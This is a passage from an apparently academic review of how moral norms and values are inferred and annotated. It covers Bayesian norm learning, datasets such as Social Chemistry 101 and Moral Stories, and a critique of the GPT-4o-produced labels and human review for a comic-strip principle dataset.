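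Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of 35 points. When violations were rare, the learner's recall (the share of permitted routes that it used) rose from 43 per cent after one observation to 96 per cent after 20. Its precision (the share of its routes that complied with the real norms) rose only from 63 to 65 per cent. So the learner soon stopped avoiding permitted routes, but about a third of the routes it used still broke a norm. Two older methods did far worse, though the researchers note that the norms were written in a form that suited their own method. All the travellers were programs, and *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) reports that there is little research on how norms are inferred, apart from a few simulations like this one.

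### An example with a tidy bedroom

The numbers in this example are invented. A child tidies his room only when a parent asks, and an observer is considering two norms, "be tidy" and "obey your parents". For simplicity, the observer assumes that exactly one is in force and gives each a prior of 50 per cent.

If the child follows "be tidy", he tidies on 80 per cent of evenings, whether or not anyone asks. If he follows "obey your parents", he tidies on 90 per cent of the evenings when a parent asks and on 10 per cent of the evenings when no parent asks. The observer watches for six evenings.

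| Evening | Parent asks | Child tidies | Likelihood under "be tidy" | Likelihood under "obey your parents" | Posterior for "obey your parents" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 56% |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 59% |
| 4 | No | No | 0.2 | 0.9 | 86% |
| 5 | No | No | 0.2 | 0.9 | 97% |
| 6 | No | No | 0.2 | 0.9 | 99% |

Three evenings of good behaviour raise the posterior only from 50 to 59 per cent, because both norms predict a tidy room when a parent asks. The first evening when nobody asks changes it much more. If the parents asked every evening, the observer could watch for a month and still be fairly unsure.

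In some settings, no amount of observation can show which norm an agent is following. Cranefield and colleagues describe a traveller at a fork with two ways on, where a norm against going left has the same effect as a norm requiring the traveller to go right. Every observation is equally likely under both norms, so the odds between them never change. The same is true of "be tidy" and "be tidy until next March, then stop" for anyone watching before March. Bayesian updating therefore leaves Kripke's puzzle unsolved, because the odds between the ordinary rule and such a deviant one stay where the prior set them. In practice, observers exclude deviant rules in advance. Cranefield explains in a talk, *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, that the candidate norms come from a prespecified language.

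The table leaves out sanctions. Suppose the child gets a scolding for the mess on each of the last three evenings. If the household's norm is "be tidy", such a scolding has a probability of, say, 0.6. If the norm is only "obey your parents", the probability is 0.05, because the child has disobeyed nobody. Each scolding therefore divides the odds of "obey your parents" against "be tidy" by 12. After three, the posterior for "obey your parents" falls from 99 to 7 per cent, and the posterior for "be tidy" rises to 93 per cent.

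The child does the same things in both versions. The scoldings show what his parents expect of him, but he still does it only when somebody asks. "Be tidy" therefore better describes the household's norm, while "obey your parents" still better describes the principle he acts on. An observer who wants to know which principle the child follows should be careful about treating the scoldings as evidence.

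Scoldings may also change what the child does next. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) distinguishes sanctions as evidence that a norm exists from sanctions as a motive to comply with it. The agents in that study learn norms from collective behaviour without any sanctions, so fear of punishment cannot explain their compliance. If the child starts tidying unasked after a week of scoldings, he may have come to value a tidy room, or he may want to avoid another scolding. To tell which, we would need to observe him on evenings when his parents are away.

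### Why one panel is not enough

The caption "He tidies his room when his mother asks" would correspond to the first evening in the table and leave the observer at 53 per cent. If it said instead that nobody had asked, the same numbers would put "be tidy" at 89 per cent, since the child would tidy with probability 0.8 under that norm and 0.1 under the other. Those probabilities aren't in the panel and have to come from watching this child, or others like him, on different evenings. The calculation also considers only two norms, and a boy who tidies unasked may have another reason, such as expecting a friend or looking for a lost shoe.

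To separate tidiness from obedience, an observer needs to see the same boy in more than one situation, but each strip shows two boys in a single situation. Combining all the Gallant panels would not help much, even with his name put back. His writers have him behave well every time, so he would tidy whether or not his mother asked, as would any boy who cared about both tidiness and obedience. The strip would show which mattered more to him only if the two conflicted, for instance if his mother called him to dinner while his toys were still all over the floor.

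## Choosing the list of principles

In the 2022 version of the task, no model could have labelled the panel about the broken camera "honesty", because honesty was not one of the 13 labels. A model would have had to label the boy's confession as humility, respect or whatever else on the list came closest. The form of the answers, which is chosen before any model is trained, therefore determines much of what a model can output.

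Researchers have tried having a model write the principle as a free sentence, pick a label from a fixed list, or apply rules that the user supplies with the case. For the camera, a free sentence might be "You should own up when you break something", a label might be "be honest", and a supplied rule might be one that the boy's parents have put on the fridge.

### Free sentences

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 292,000 "rules of thumb" from crowd workers. Each rule is a judgment of an action, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". The workers read 104,000 one-sentence situations and wrote one to five rules for each. The situations came from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and ROCStories, a collection of everyday stories.

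One situation can involve rules that have little to do with each other. "Punching a friend who stole from me" produced four: injuring people is unacceptable, people should not steal, betraying a friend is bad, and wanting revenge is OK. Two apply to the narrator and two to the friend. A single label such as "nonviolent" would keep only the first rule. The broken camera example could also have two rules, one about looking after other people's things and one about owning up.

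Workers also labelled each rule along 12 dimensions, such as whether the action is good or bad, whether it is legal, how many people would probably agree, and how much pressure people feel to comply. One dimension links the rule to moral foundations, a psychological theory that traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. So the dataset also contains a short fixed list, but it keeps each rule's sentence alongside the label.

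About 260,000 of the 292,000 rules are distinct, even though the instructions asked for rules that would apply to more than one situation. For example, a rule against being selfish was general enough, but one against refusing to share macaroni cheese with a younger brother was not. Because so few rules repeat, a program has few examples of each rule to learn from, and nobody can mark its answers simply by checking whether the words match.

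In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) worked in the other direction, from the norm to the story. They gave each crowd worker three norms from Social Chemistry 101, and the worker wrote a story around one of their choice. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. He can walk her on the leash for an hour or let her run loose, and the worker wrote a consequence for each choice. The dataset has 12,000 such stories.

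With this order, the norm fits the story by design, and no annotator has to guess it afterwards. The comic strip's writers also had a lesson in mind for each panel, but the strip doesn't print it. However, Emelin and colleagues left out norms that were controversial or that few contributors accepted, so the stories contain less disagreement than ordinary life does.

### Two norms for one action

A system called ClarityEthic writes two norms for an action, one in favour of it and one against. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms*, built it from three small language models:

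1. The first explains why someone might support the action, and separately why someone might oppose it.
2. The second condenses each explanation into a short norm.
3. The third predicts whether people would support or oppose the action.

For a woman who stays silent about a crime, the two norms are "It is bad to be a snitch" and "It is good to speak up against crimes". The system's output favours speaking up.

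In training, ChatGPT supplied the explanations. Sun and colleagues then used a method called contrastive learning, so that two actions under the same norm, such as shooing a bear away and shooting it, would lead to similar generated norms. In simplified form, the loss to minimise is:

L = max(d(e₁, e₂) − d(e₁, e₃) + α, 0)

Here e₁ and e₂ are numerical representations of the norms generated for two actions that fall under the same norm, e₃ is the representation for an unrelated action, and d is the distance between two representations. The loss is zero when e₃ is further from e₁ than e₂ is by at least the margin α.

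Sun and colleagues state that the third model was trained with norms and explanations but receives only the action when it makes a prediction. The two norms therefore do not influence the verdict, which only determines which of them the system presents as the explanation. Even if a user finds that norm persuasive, the system may have reached its verdict for some other reason.

ClarityEthic correctly predicted the verdict for 83.8 per cent of actions from Moral Stories. The best rival model scored 81.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and GPT-4o scored 75.2 per cent. The improvement over the best rival is small, and Emelin and colleagues had already reported 84 per cent in 2021 with an ordinary classifier that saw only the action. The two tests may not have used the same stories, since Sun and colleagues got only 80.2 per cent from the same kind of classifier.

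Human raters scored ClarityEthic's norms reasonably well, at 2.28 out of 3 for relevance and 2.42 for plausibility. GPT-4o's norms scored 2.08 and 2.50. BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely the wording matches the reference norms, gave ClarityEthic only 6.1 out of 100, though this was the highest score in the comparison. A norm can evidently be sensible without sharing many words with the reference, so free sentences take a lot of work to mark.

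Sun and colleagues also tested the system on ETHICS, a dataset organised around broad moral concepts such as justice and duty. It scored 76.1 per cent overall, against 72.7 per cent for the best rival, though several rivals did better on the questions about duty. ETHICS has no norms for individual actions, so the researchers trained the system on one-line descriptions of the concepts. In one of their examples, a mother who stays at home expects her husband to look after the children, and the norm both for and against her is "Refer to the deontology". Deontology is the ethics of duty, which is relevant here, but the label is too broad to show what the two sides disagree about.

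### From free answers to 13 labels

In 2022, Al Nahian and colleagues made the first list of principles for the comic strip by letting annotators describe each panel's principle in their own words. The researchers independently sorted the answers into categories, compared their results, and repeated the process until they agreed on 16 categories. They then dropped the three least common, leaving 13.

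Annotators saw the team's list of example principles, which may have influenced their answers. They could ignore the list, but the researchers describe it as the most "leading" part of the instructions, and several final labels (humility, respect, politeness, attentiveness) closely match entries on it. "Don't lie" was also an example, but honesty is not among the 13 final labels. Perhaps few annotators mentioned it, or the researchers included it under another label.

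The team also made a shorter list of eight by merging labels that seemed close in meaning, mostly ones with few panels. They mention only two of the merges, but readers can infer the rest from the number of panels under each label before and after. Respect, law-abiding, friendliness, cleanliness and self-care stayed as they were.

| Label on the list of 8 | Panels | Labels from the list of 13 that went into it |
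|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 163 | Attentiveness (75), patience (38), caution (37), sensibleness (13) |
| Humility | 107 | Politeness (61), humility (46) |
| Cooperation | 107 | Cooperation (65), assistiveness (42) |

Sensibleness went from the rarest label to the most common, though only 13 of its 163 panels had that label before. The number of panels cannot have been the only criterion for keeping a label, since attentiveness, which had 75 panels, disappeared while self-care, which had 36, remained a separate label.

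One can test whether two labels overlap by looking for actions that fit one and not the other. The boy at the salad bar is assisting his friend on crutches, but it would be a stretch to say they are cooperating. Two boys carrying a table are cooperating, and neither is obviously assisting the other. Either word would fit many other actions, such as helping a sister with the washing-up. Al Nahian and colleagues suspect that their annotators drew the line between cooperation and assistiveness in different places, so merging the two labels seems fair.

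For patience, the researchers' reason is that being patient is a way of being sensible. If so, "sensible" is the wider label, because wearing a coat in the snow is sensible and takes no patience. Calling a boy who waits his turn "sensible" would then be true but vaguer than calling him "patient". But patience isn't always sensible, as when a boy waits an hour for a bus that has stopped running. "Sensible" also misses the main reason people praise waiting one's turn, which is that it is fair to the others in the queue.

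Merging politeness into humility is harder to defend. A boy can say "please" and "thank you" while thinking he is the best player in the team. After the merger, "humility" counts as the correct answer for all 61 politeness panels, so a model can score well by learning to describe them wrongly. Renaming the merged label, for example to "courtesy and modesty", would have avoided this.

Merging principles gives each label more training examples. The average label had 47 training panels on the longer list and 77 on the shorter one. A model is also no longer penalised for choosing the wrong one of two near-synonyms. But its answers are less useful. A boy who pushes into a queue, one who crosses the road without looking and one who ignores his teacher would all get "sensibleness", though the first needs to wait, the second to look and the third to listen.

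A shorter list also makes it easier to be right by chance. Two panels drawn at random share a label about 10 per cent of the time with 13 labels and 15 per cent with eight, so better recognition does not explain all of even the small rise in accuracy that followed (from 32 to 35 per cent for the text-only model). It is safer to store the finer labels and merge them only for training, because splitting a merged label such as "sensibleness" would mean relabelling its panels.

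### Schwartz's circle and the 54 values

For the 2025 dataset, Al Nahian and colleagues started from a list of 54 values because they expected free answers to be too diverse for a model to generalise from. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) compiled the list in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, taking most of it from the work of Shalom Schwartz.

Schwartz derives values from the universal needs of individuals and societies. On his definition, security and independence are values, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. His ten basic values form a circle, in which neighbouring values are easy to pursue together and opposite ones tend to conflict. They fall into four groups, listed here in the order in which they come round the circle:

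| Group | Basic values | Examples from the list of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Be creative, be daring, have pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Be ambitious, have wealth |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Have a safe country, be compliant, be respecting traditions |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Be helpful, be just |

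Openness to change is opposite to conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite to self-transcendence. A boy who insists on choosing his own bedtime is pursuing self-direction, which conflicts with conformity. Hedonism belongs partly to self-enhancement as well.

Of the 54 values, 45 come from Schwartz's survey. Kiesel and colleagues added nine from three other surveys, including "have privacy" and "be behaving properly". They sorted all 54 into 20 categories, most of which subdivide Schwartz's ten. Security, for example, splits into personal and societal security. They also asked their annotators what was missing and received 48 suggestions, such as "be fair" and "be modern". Existing values already covered most of these suggestions, so the list seems fairly complete for arguments.

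The scheme suits the comic strip less well. It classes "Be neat and tidy" as a form of personal security, which overstates the importance of picking up one's socks. It puts "Be responsible" under benevolence, although a boy who does his homework before watching television mainly benefits himself. The categories matter less than the values if a model only has to choose a value, but anyone who groups the answers by category will count doing homework as benevolence.

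### Cutting the list to 27

Some of the 54 values, such as "have no debts", are barely relevant to a comic strip about young children. To find the relevant ones, Al Nahian and colleagues ran Kiesel and colleagues' model on the comic's action texts and kept 27 values that it predicted. They don't list the 27 or say how often the model had to predict a value for them to keep it.

This was quick, but the model had learned from arguments about questions such as whether to adopt an austerity regime, and people argue about very different things from those parents teach. Of the 5,270 arguments in its training collection, 5,020 were American. About 25 per cent of the American arguments appeal to "be just" and 23 per cent to "have a stable society", but only 3.1 per cent appeal to "be polite", 1.2 per cent to "be honouring elders" and 0.2 per cent, or about ten arguments, to "be neat and tidy". In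 the 2022 comic data, by contrast, 11 per cent of panels have the label cleanliness and 8 per cent politeness.

A model with about ten examples of tidiness may never predict it, and a value that is never predicted drops off the list, even if Gallant often tidies his room. Wrongly predicting "have a stable society" for a panel about sharing crayons matters less, because it only adds a label that annotators can ignore. The prompt for GPT-4o offered some protection against missing values by letting it propose a new principle when none on the list fitted. But a passable substitute, such as "have good health" for washing hands, could easily hide the fact that a principle is missing.

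The model also warranted caution for general reasons. Kiesel and colleagues report an average F1 of only 0.25. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most instances of a label and seldom applies it wrongly. Some of the same researchers later judged the collection rather small for training. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) enlarged it to 9,324 arguments in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* and found that a BERT model improved. A model trained on the larger collection might have made a better cut, but it would still have learned from arguments.

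*Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), a study of subjectivity in value labels, shortened the same taxonomy to the eight categories that annotators had chosen most often, from caring (3,613 annotations) down to universal concern (1,669). This also removes rare values, but based on human judgements about the texts themselves. The same method could have been used for the comic. If three people answered yes or no to all 54 values for 100 panels, they would make 16,200 judgements, compared with the roughly 850,000 that Kiesel and colleagues collected.

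### Rules supplied at the time of use

A list of principles is awkward to change once a classifier has learned it. Adding "be honest" to the fine-tuned BERT's list would mean relabelling panels and retraining. A general-purpose language model can take the list from its prompt, as GPT-4o did when it labelled the comic, so another user could supply a different list or a set of specific rules.

Supplying the relevant rule can make a classifier much more accurate. Emelin and colleagues trained one that classified 84 per cent of actions correctly when given only the action, and 92 per cent when also given the story's norm. Adding the situation and the person's intention raised this only to 93 per cent. But most people already accept the norms in those stories, so the test doesn't show whether a model would follow an unusual rule.

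In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested this in content moderation, which means deciding which online comments break a site's rules. A model reads a comment and the rules for one of four settings, and anything the rules don't forbid is allowed. Each rule combines a behaviour with a target. For instance, the shopping site forbids all insults, but the esports chat forbids only those about gender, so a comment that calls somebody an idiot breaks the shopping site's rules but not the esports chat's.

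The models had trouble with permissive rules. GPT-4.1's precision, roughly the share of its objections that were correct, was 0.72 for the shopping site and 0.51 for the esports chat. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words and disregard the rule that permits them. That is plausible, but part of the drop may occur because the shopping rules forbid many more of the 2,000 test comments, including 591 general insults, and precision tends to be higher when more comments break the rules. A better test would use only the comments whose correct verdict changes between the two sites and count how often the model's verdict changes too.

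The reference labels also call for some caution, because three language models produced them and a person decided only when all three disagreed. Two of the three, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-v3.1, were also among the models tested, which may have favoured them. On the changing rules, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered another model's from 0.57 to 0.55, though Dong and colleagues conclude that such reasoning can be counterproductive. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average for six models by 0.03. The leading models in the study date from 2025, so newer ones may follow such rules better.

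GMP also has a task with a fixed list of 12 violations, in which a comment can have several labels, as 81 per cent of the offending comments do. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed many of the rarer violations, so its F1 fell from 0.79 when each labelling decision had equal weight to 0.54 when each label had equal weight. Allowing several answers would suit the comic, where "be responsible" and "be compliant" can both be right, but a model could still score well by identifying only the common principles.

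Rules supplied to the model would suit a particular household better than any list of principles. "No television before homework, except on Fridays" has an exception that "be responsible" cannot express, and a model given the rule could apply it. But somebody has to write the rules down, and parents seldom do this for most of what Gallant gets right. A program could search the 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry 101 for those closest to a panel, and a parent could then cross out the ones that don't apply at home.

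## How the correct answers were decided

Al Nahian and colleagues first asked crowd workers to decide which of the 27 principles was the right answer for each panel. They were dissatisfied with the result, so they asked GPT-4o instead. A classifier's score on the 2025 dataset therefore measures how often it agrees with GPT-4o, and reflects accuracy only to the extent that GPT-4o's answers are correct.

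### The crowd workers' labels

The team recruited 150 workers from English-speaking countries. Each worker saw eight panels, each with its picture and caption, and picked from the list the three principles that best represented what the action upheld or violated. Three workers labelled each panel, so the exercise covered 400 panels, about half the total. The principle with the most votes became the label.

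The workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.54, which the team calls moderate. Workers often picked different principles for the same panel, partly because people interpret principles differently and partly because an action can fit several principles. Many principles ended up with few labelled examples, which makes them hard for a classifier to learn.

Reducing nine votes to one label probably made the labels even less consistent. If all three workers pick "be responsible" and "be compliant" for the boy with his books, and disagree only about the third principle, those two principles get three votes each. Only one can be the label, and the paper gives no rule for choosing. On a similar panel the choice might go the other way, and the classifier would get two different labels even though the workers had agreed on both principles.

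### What a kappa of 0.54 means

Kappa measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance. Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories*, give the formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ, the observed agreement, is the share of pairs of raters who chose the same label, averaged over the panels. Pₑ is the agreement expected if everyone chose at random but used each label as often as the group did overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

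In this invented example, three raters each choose one label for four panels:

| Panel | Responsible | Compliant | Helpful | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies before watching television | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Serves a friend on crutches | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tidies his room when asked | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Feeds the dog | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

Eight of the 12 pairs agree, so Pₒ is 0.667. "Responsible" received half of the votes and the other two labels a quarter each, so Pₑ = 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. Kappa is therefore (0.667 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 0.47.

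The standard formula for kappa assumes that each rater gives each panel one label, but each crowd worker gave three, and Al Nahian and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the formula. They can't have treated the nine votes as coming from nine raters, because kappa could then never exceed 0.25. Even if all three workers picked the same three principles, only 9 of the 36 pairs of votes would match.

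They may have used only one of each worker's three choices, in which case two workers agreed on it somewhat more than half the time. Or they may have treated each principle as a separate yes-or-no question, as Moons and Vandervieren do for raters who can choose several labels. Two workers then agree about a principle if both pick it or both leave it out. Since each worker picks three of the 27 principles, two workers would agree on about 80 per cent of these questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.54 implies they agreed on 91 per cent. If all the principles were equally popular, two workers would have had about 1.8 of their three choices in common, compared with 0.33 by chance.

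On that reading, the workers agreed rather well, given how long the list was. Before concluding that people were too inconsistent, the team could have kept the two principles with the most votes, as it later did with GPT-4o's answers.

### GPT-4o's labels

GPT-4o was given only the crowd workers' descriptions of the scenes, not the pictures. A second worker had checked each description for anything missing. GPT-4o was prompted to list at least two principles, starting with the most representative, and to explain each.

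The team ran the prompt five times for every panel. The most frequent first answer became Principle 1. The most frequent second answer became Principle 2, unless it was already Principle 1, in which case the team used the next most frequent second answer. If two principles tied, the team chose one at random. For example, if "be responsible" and "be compliant" were each the first answer in two of the five runs, either could become Principle 1. The other would then be an error under strict scoring, which accepts only Principle 1.

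Al Nahian and colleagues take repeated answers as a sign of the model's confidence. Repetition does remove some accidental variation, but a model that misunderstands a principle will probably misunderstand it all five times. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's correction for related observations shows how little the extra answers may add:

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of answers and r is the correlation between them. If r were 0.8 (an invented figure), five answers would count as about 1.2 independent answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can also greatly reduce the effective number of votes in panels of language model judges.

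Repeating one prompt also cannot show what a different prompt would have produced. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), language models labelled tweets for offensive language and hate speech under six task designs. Across the designs, the share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, and the share labelled hate speech had one of 5.1. For people using five versions of the task, the figures were 3.3 and 2.7 points, though the versions were not the same as the models'. Asking about both labels together made people report less offensive language and the models report more. Listing the principles in a different order, or asking for three of them, might likewise have changed some of the labels for the comic.

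Repeated answers from a language model also don't reproduce the variety that several people would provide. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models' labels are distributed differently from human opinions, and that it is hard to get models to answer as diversely as people, even by prompting them to adopt different personas.

Still, replacing crowd workers with a model can be reasonable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models, human coders and 165 American crowd workers on texts from published studies. The models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders consistently less. But agreement fell for both the models and the coders on less reliable tasks, so using a model does not remove a task's ambiguity.

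### What the reviewers approved

Al Nahian and colleagues then asked people to check GPT-4o's answers. Each reviewer saw the scene, the action, the compliance information and the two proposed principles, and could choose either principle, both or "None". In a pilot with 50 panels and two reviewers for each, reviewers agreed with at least one principle 91 per cent of the time. The team then labelled the remaining panels and drew 100 at random for a further check, in which reviewers agreed with at least one principle 93 per cent of the time and with both 61 per cent of the time.

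The reviews cover at most 150 of the 819 panels, or 18 per cent. The only support for the other labels is GPT-4o's output, although the paper describes the principles as "subsequently verified by humans".

In the larger check, reviewers accepted at least one of the two proposed labels in 93 per cent of cases and both in 61 per cent, so they accepted exactly one in 32 per cent. That means they accepted 154 of every 200 labels (2 × 61 + 32), or 77 per cent. The paper doesn't report approval separately for Principle 1, the only label that strict scoring treats as correct. It could be anywhere from 61 to 93 per cent.

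Reviewers may not have meant to reject every principle they left unticked. A reviewer who thinks "be responsible" fits the studying panel best might tick it and move on, without meaning to reject "be compliant". Some approvals may also mean little, because broad principles fit many actions. A good check would have been to show some reviewers two principles from a different panel. If they still accepted at least one of them half the time, for example, 93 per cent would be much less impressive.

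### Choosing without a suggestion

In the 2022 study, Al Nahian and colleagues gave workers a harder task. The workers read a panel's scene description and quotation, without seeing the picture or a proposed answer, and ranked the three best principles from the full list of 13. The test used one panel for each principle and collected 25 rankings for each panel.

The reference principle came first in 16.3 per cent of the rankings, compared with 7.7 per cent by chance. It was among the top three in 36.9 per cent, compared with 23.1 per cent by chance. The paper gives 13.9 per cent for first place, but its figures for the 13 principles average 16.3. It also gives a total of 625 rankings, but 25 for each of 13 panels makes 325, and the repeat with the shorter list of eight adds 200, for a total of 525.

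Results for individual panels varied widely around the average. People put friendliness and patience first in 36 per cent of rankings for the panels with those labels. Nobody put cleanliness first for the cleanliness panel, and only one person in 25 included it in the top three, where random guessing would have put it about six times. So people were avoiding that answer, either because the reference label was wrong or because the text left out something obvious in the picture.

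Each principle has only one panel, so a single odd panel greatly affects the result. If the 13 panels count as a sample of those the researchers might have used, a rough 95 per cent interval for first-choice accuracy is about 7 to 25 per cent, which just includes the chance level.

Reducing the list to eight principles raised first-choice accuracy to 23.5 per cent, though the accuracy expected by chance also rose, to 12.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that accuracy was high for friendliness (56 per cent on the shorter list) because people choose it when the other principles confuse them. That is plausible, but testing it would require knowing how often people chose friendliness for the other panels.

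The paper also concludes that its models outperformed humans. The text-only classifier got 32.3 per cent right with 13 principles, and its accuracy is still 29.7 per cent when averaged over the principles, as the human accuracy was. However, only the classifier had been trained on the dataset, as in the team's 2019 comparison on acceptability, so the result mainly shows that it had learned some of the dataset's labelling patterns.

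It is tempting to set the reviewers' 93 per cent against these much lower figures and attribute the whole difference to the suggested answers. But almost everything else changed too:

| | Ranking in 2022 | Review in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rank three of 13 principles | Accept one, both or neither of two |
| Reference labels | One, sorted from annotators' free answers | Two, from GPT-4o |
| Panels | 13, one per principle | 100, drawn at random |
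| Result | 16.3% for first choice, 36.9% for top three | 93% for at least one, 61% for both |

Even so, approval is weaker evidence than an unprompted choice. A reviewer who accepts "be responsible" judges only that it fits, and perhaps a dozen other principles would have fitted as well. Someone who picks it from a list of 27 prefers it to the alternatives. If several people independently pick the same principle, their agreement is hard to explain except by something in the panel or in what they all believe. Reviewers who see the same suggestion may also agree because of the suggestion.

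The team could make a much better comparison by checking how often the workers' unprompted choices included at least one of GPT-4o's labels. It already has three choices from each of three workers for 400 panels, and GPT-4o's two labels for the same panels. A worker choosing three principles at random would include at least one of those two labels about 21 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't report the workers' actual rate.

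### Whether a suggestion sways people

Several recent experiments have tested how a model's suggestions affect the people who label data. The worry is that these people will anchor, or rely too heavily on the first answer they see.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) is the most relevant study because its task also had a fixed list of labels and often more than one good answer. In the main part of the experiment, crowd workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, with five workers per excerpt. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw labels from GPT-4 as text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

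Without suggestions, a majority of the workers chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, this rose to between 81 and 87 per cent. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8 per cent to as much as 38 per cent, and rose most when the labels were already highlighted. The workers were no faster with suggestions, but felt more confident. They failed the basic comprehension questions about as often as before, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the increases.

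The suggestions also changed how good GPT-4 appeared to be. Schroeder and colleagues found that its average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons. The label for people who based their decisions on data went from four excerpts to 19 when workers saw the suggestions.

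For the comic, anchoring could inflate the 93 per cent without altering the labels, because the 2025 paper describes no changes to GPT-4o's labels as a result of the review. The comic's reviewers also had less freedom than Schroeder and colleagues' workers, who could choose any label on the list. A reviewer who thought the best principle for a panel was "be helpful" could only accept what GPT-4o had proposed or choose "None".

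A suggestion can mislead people even when there is a clear right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually written the suggestions and made some of them wrong. Participants caught 82 per cent of the misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong part of a table, but only 31 per cent of the errors that required understanding the labelling rules. Deciding whether a principle fits an action seems closer to this last kind of judgement. However, the experiment had no group without suggestions, so participants may have missed some of those errors simply because they were hard to spot.

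Beck and colleagues also found that participants made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure. The comic's reviewers did not have to supply a replacement when they answered "None". People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Three wrong suggestions at the start did not make participants noticeably more careful later, and a bonus for accuracy did not help either.

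GPT-4o wrote explanations for its labels, but the paper doesn't list them among the materials shown to reviewers. Leaving them out was probably wise. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral judgement with about 41 people in each group, concludes that an AI model's reasons can influence people's judgements by making the model seem unbiased.

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that hints from a model had a negligible influence on annotators labelling hate speech in combinations of text and images. Its evidence is that kappa was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 when the same annotators later labelled 500 new examples without them. But kappa here measures how far the annotators agreed with one another, so it could stay the same even if the hints moved all of them towards the model's labels. Having already worked with the hints, the annotators might also have kept labelling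 somewhat as the model did when the hints were removed.

An easy precaution is to have annotators answer before they see the model's answers. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order when labelling what texts in several languages reveal about their speakers. The model's answers were still useful for finding labels that people had missed. In the routine human labelling, precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often only about 0.5. In the comic, a reviewer who had written "be helpful" for the salad bar could then see GPT-4o's proposals and add one if it seemed right, and the team would have both answers on record.

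### When people see different values

Better procedure would not remove all the disagreement, because careful readers can see different values in the same text. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Whose Values?* with 5,211 posts from X. They asked 1,079 Americans to rate 30 posts each, scoring from 0 to 6 how strongly a post expressed each of 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's theory. Participants first received training and had to pass a short test.

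One post is a reminder that not every disability is visible. All the raters agreed that it strongly expressed universal concern and did not express tradition, but they disagreed considerably about whether it expressed humility. Some took it as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from a person's appearance.

To measure agreement, the researchers ranked the 19 values by each person's ratings of a post and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table gives the average correlation between one person's ratings and each set of ratings they were compared with.

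| Compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people who rated the post | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| Predictions adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

GPT-4o without further training did worse than a randomly chosen person, so the comic's labels, which came from GPT-4o used in the same way, may also be unreliable. However, the tasks are quite different, because a comic panel is meant to teach a lesson, while a post on X may express no value at all. The correlations also cannot be compared directly with a kappa of 0.54.

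Epstein and colleagues rightly warn that their measure understates agreement. Most ratings are zero, so small changes can rearrange the whole ranking. If two people each see one faint value in a post, but not the same one, they agree on 17 of the 19 ratings, yet the correlation is about −0.05. If neither sees any value, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the post is left out of the average.

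Some of the disagreement was predictable. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. The adjusted predictions, which used each person's answers to 25 extra questions about how they read particular posts, matched individuals' readings better than the fine-tuned model did. That would be unlikely if their differences were just random mistakes.

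### One label or a distribution

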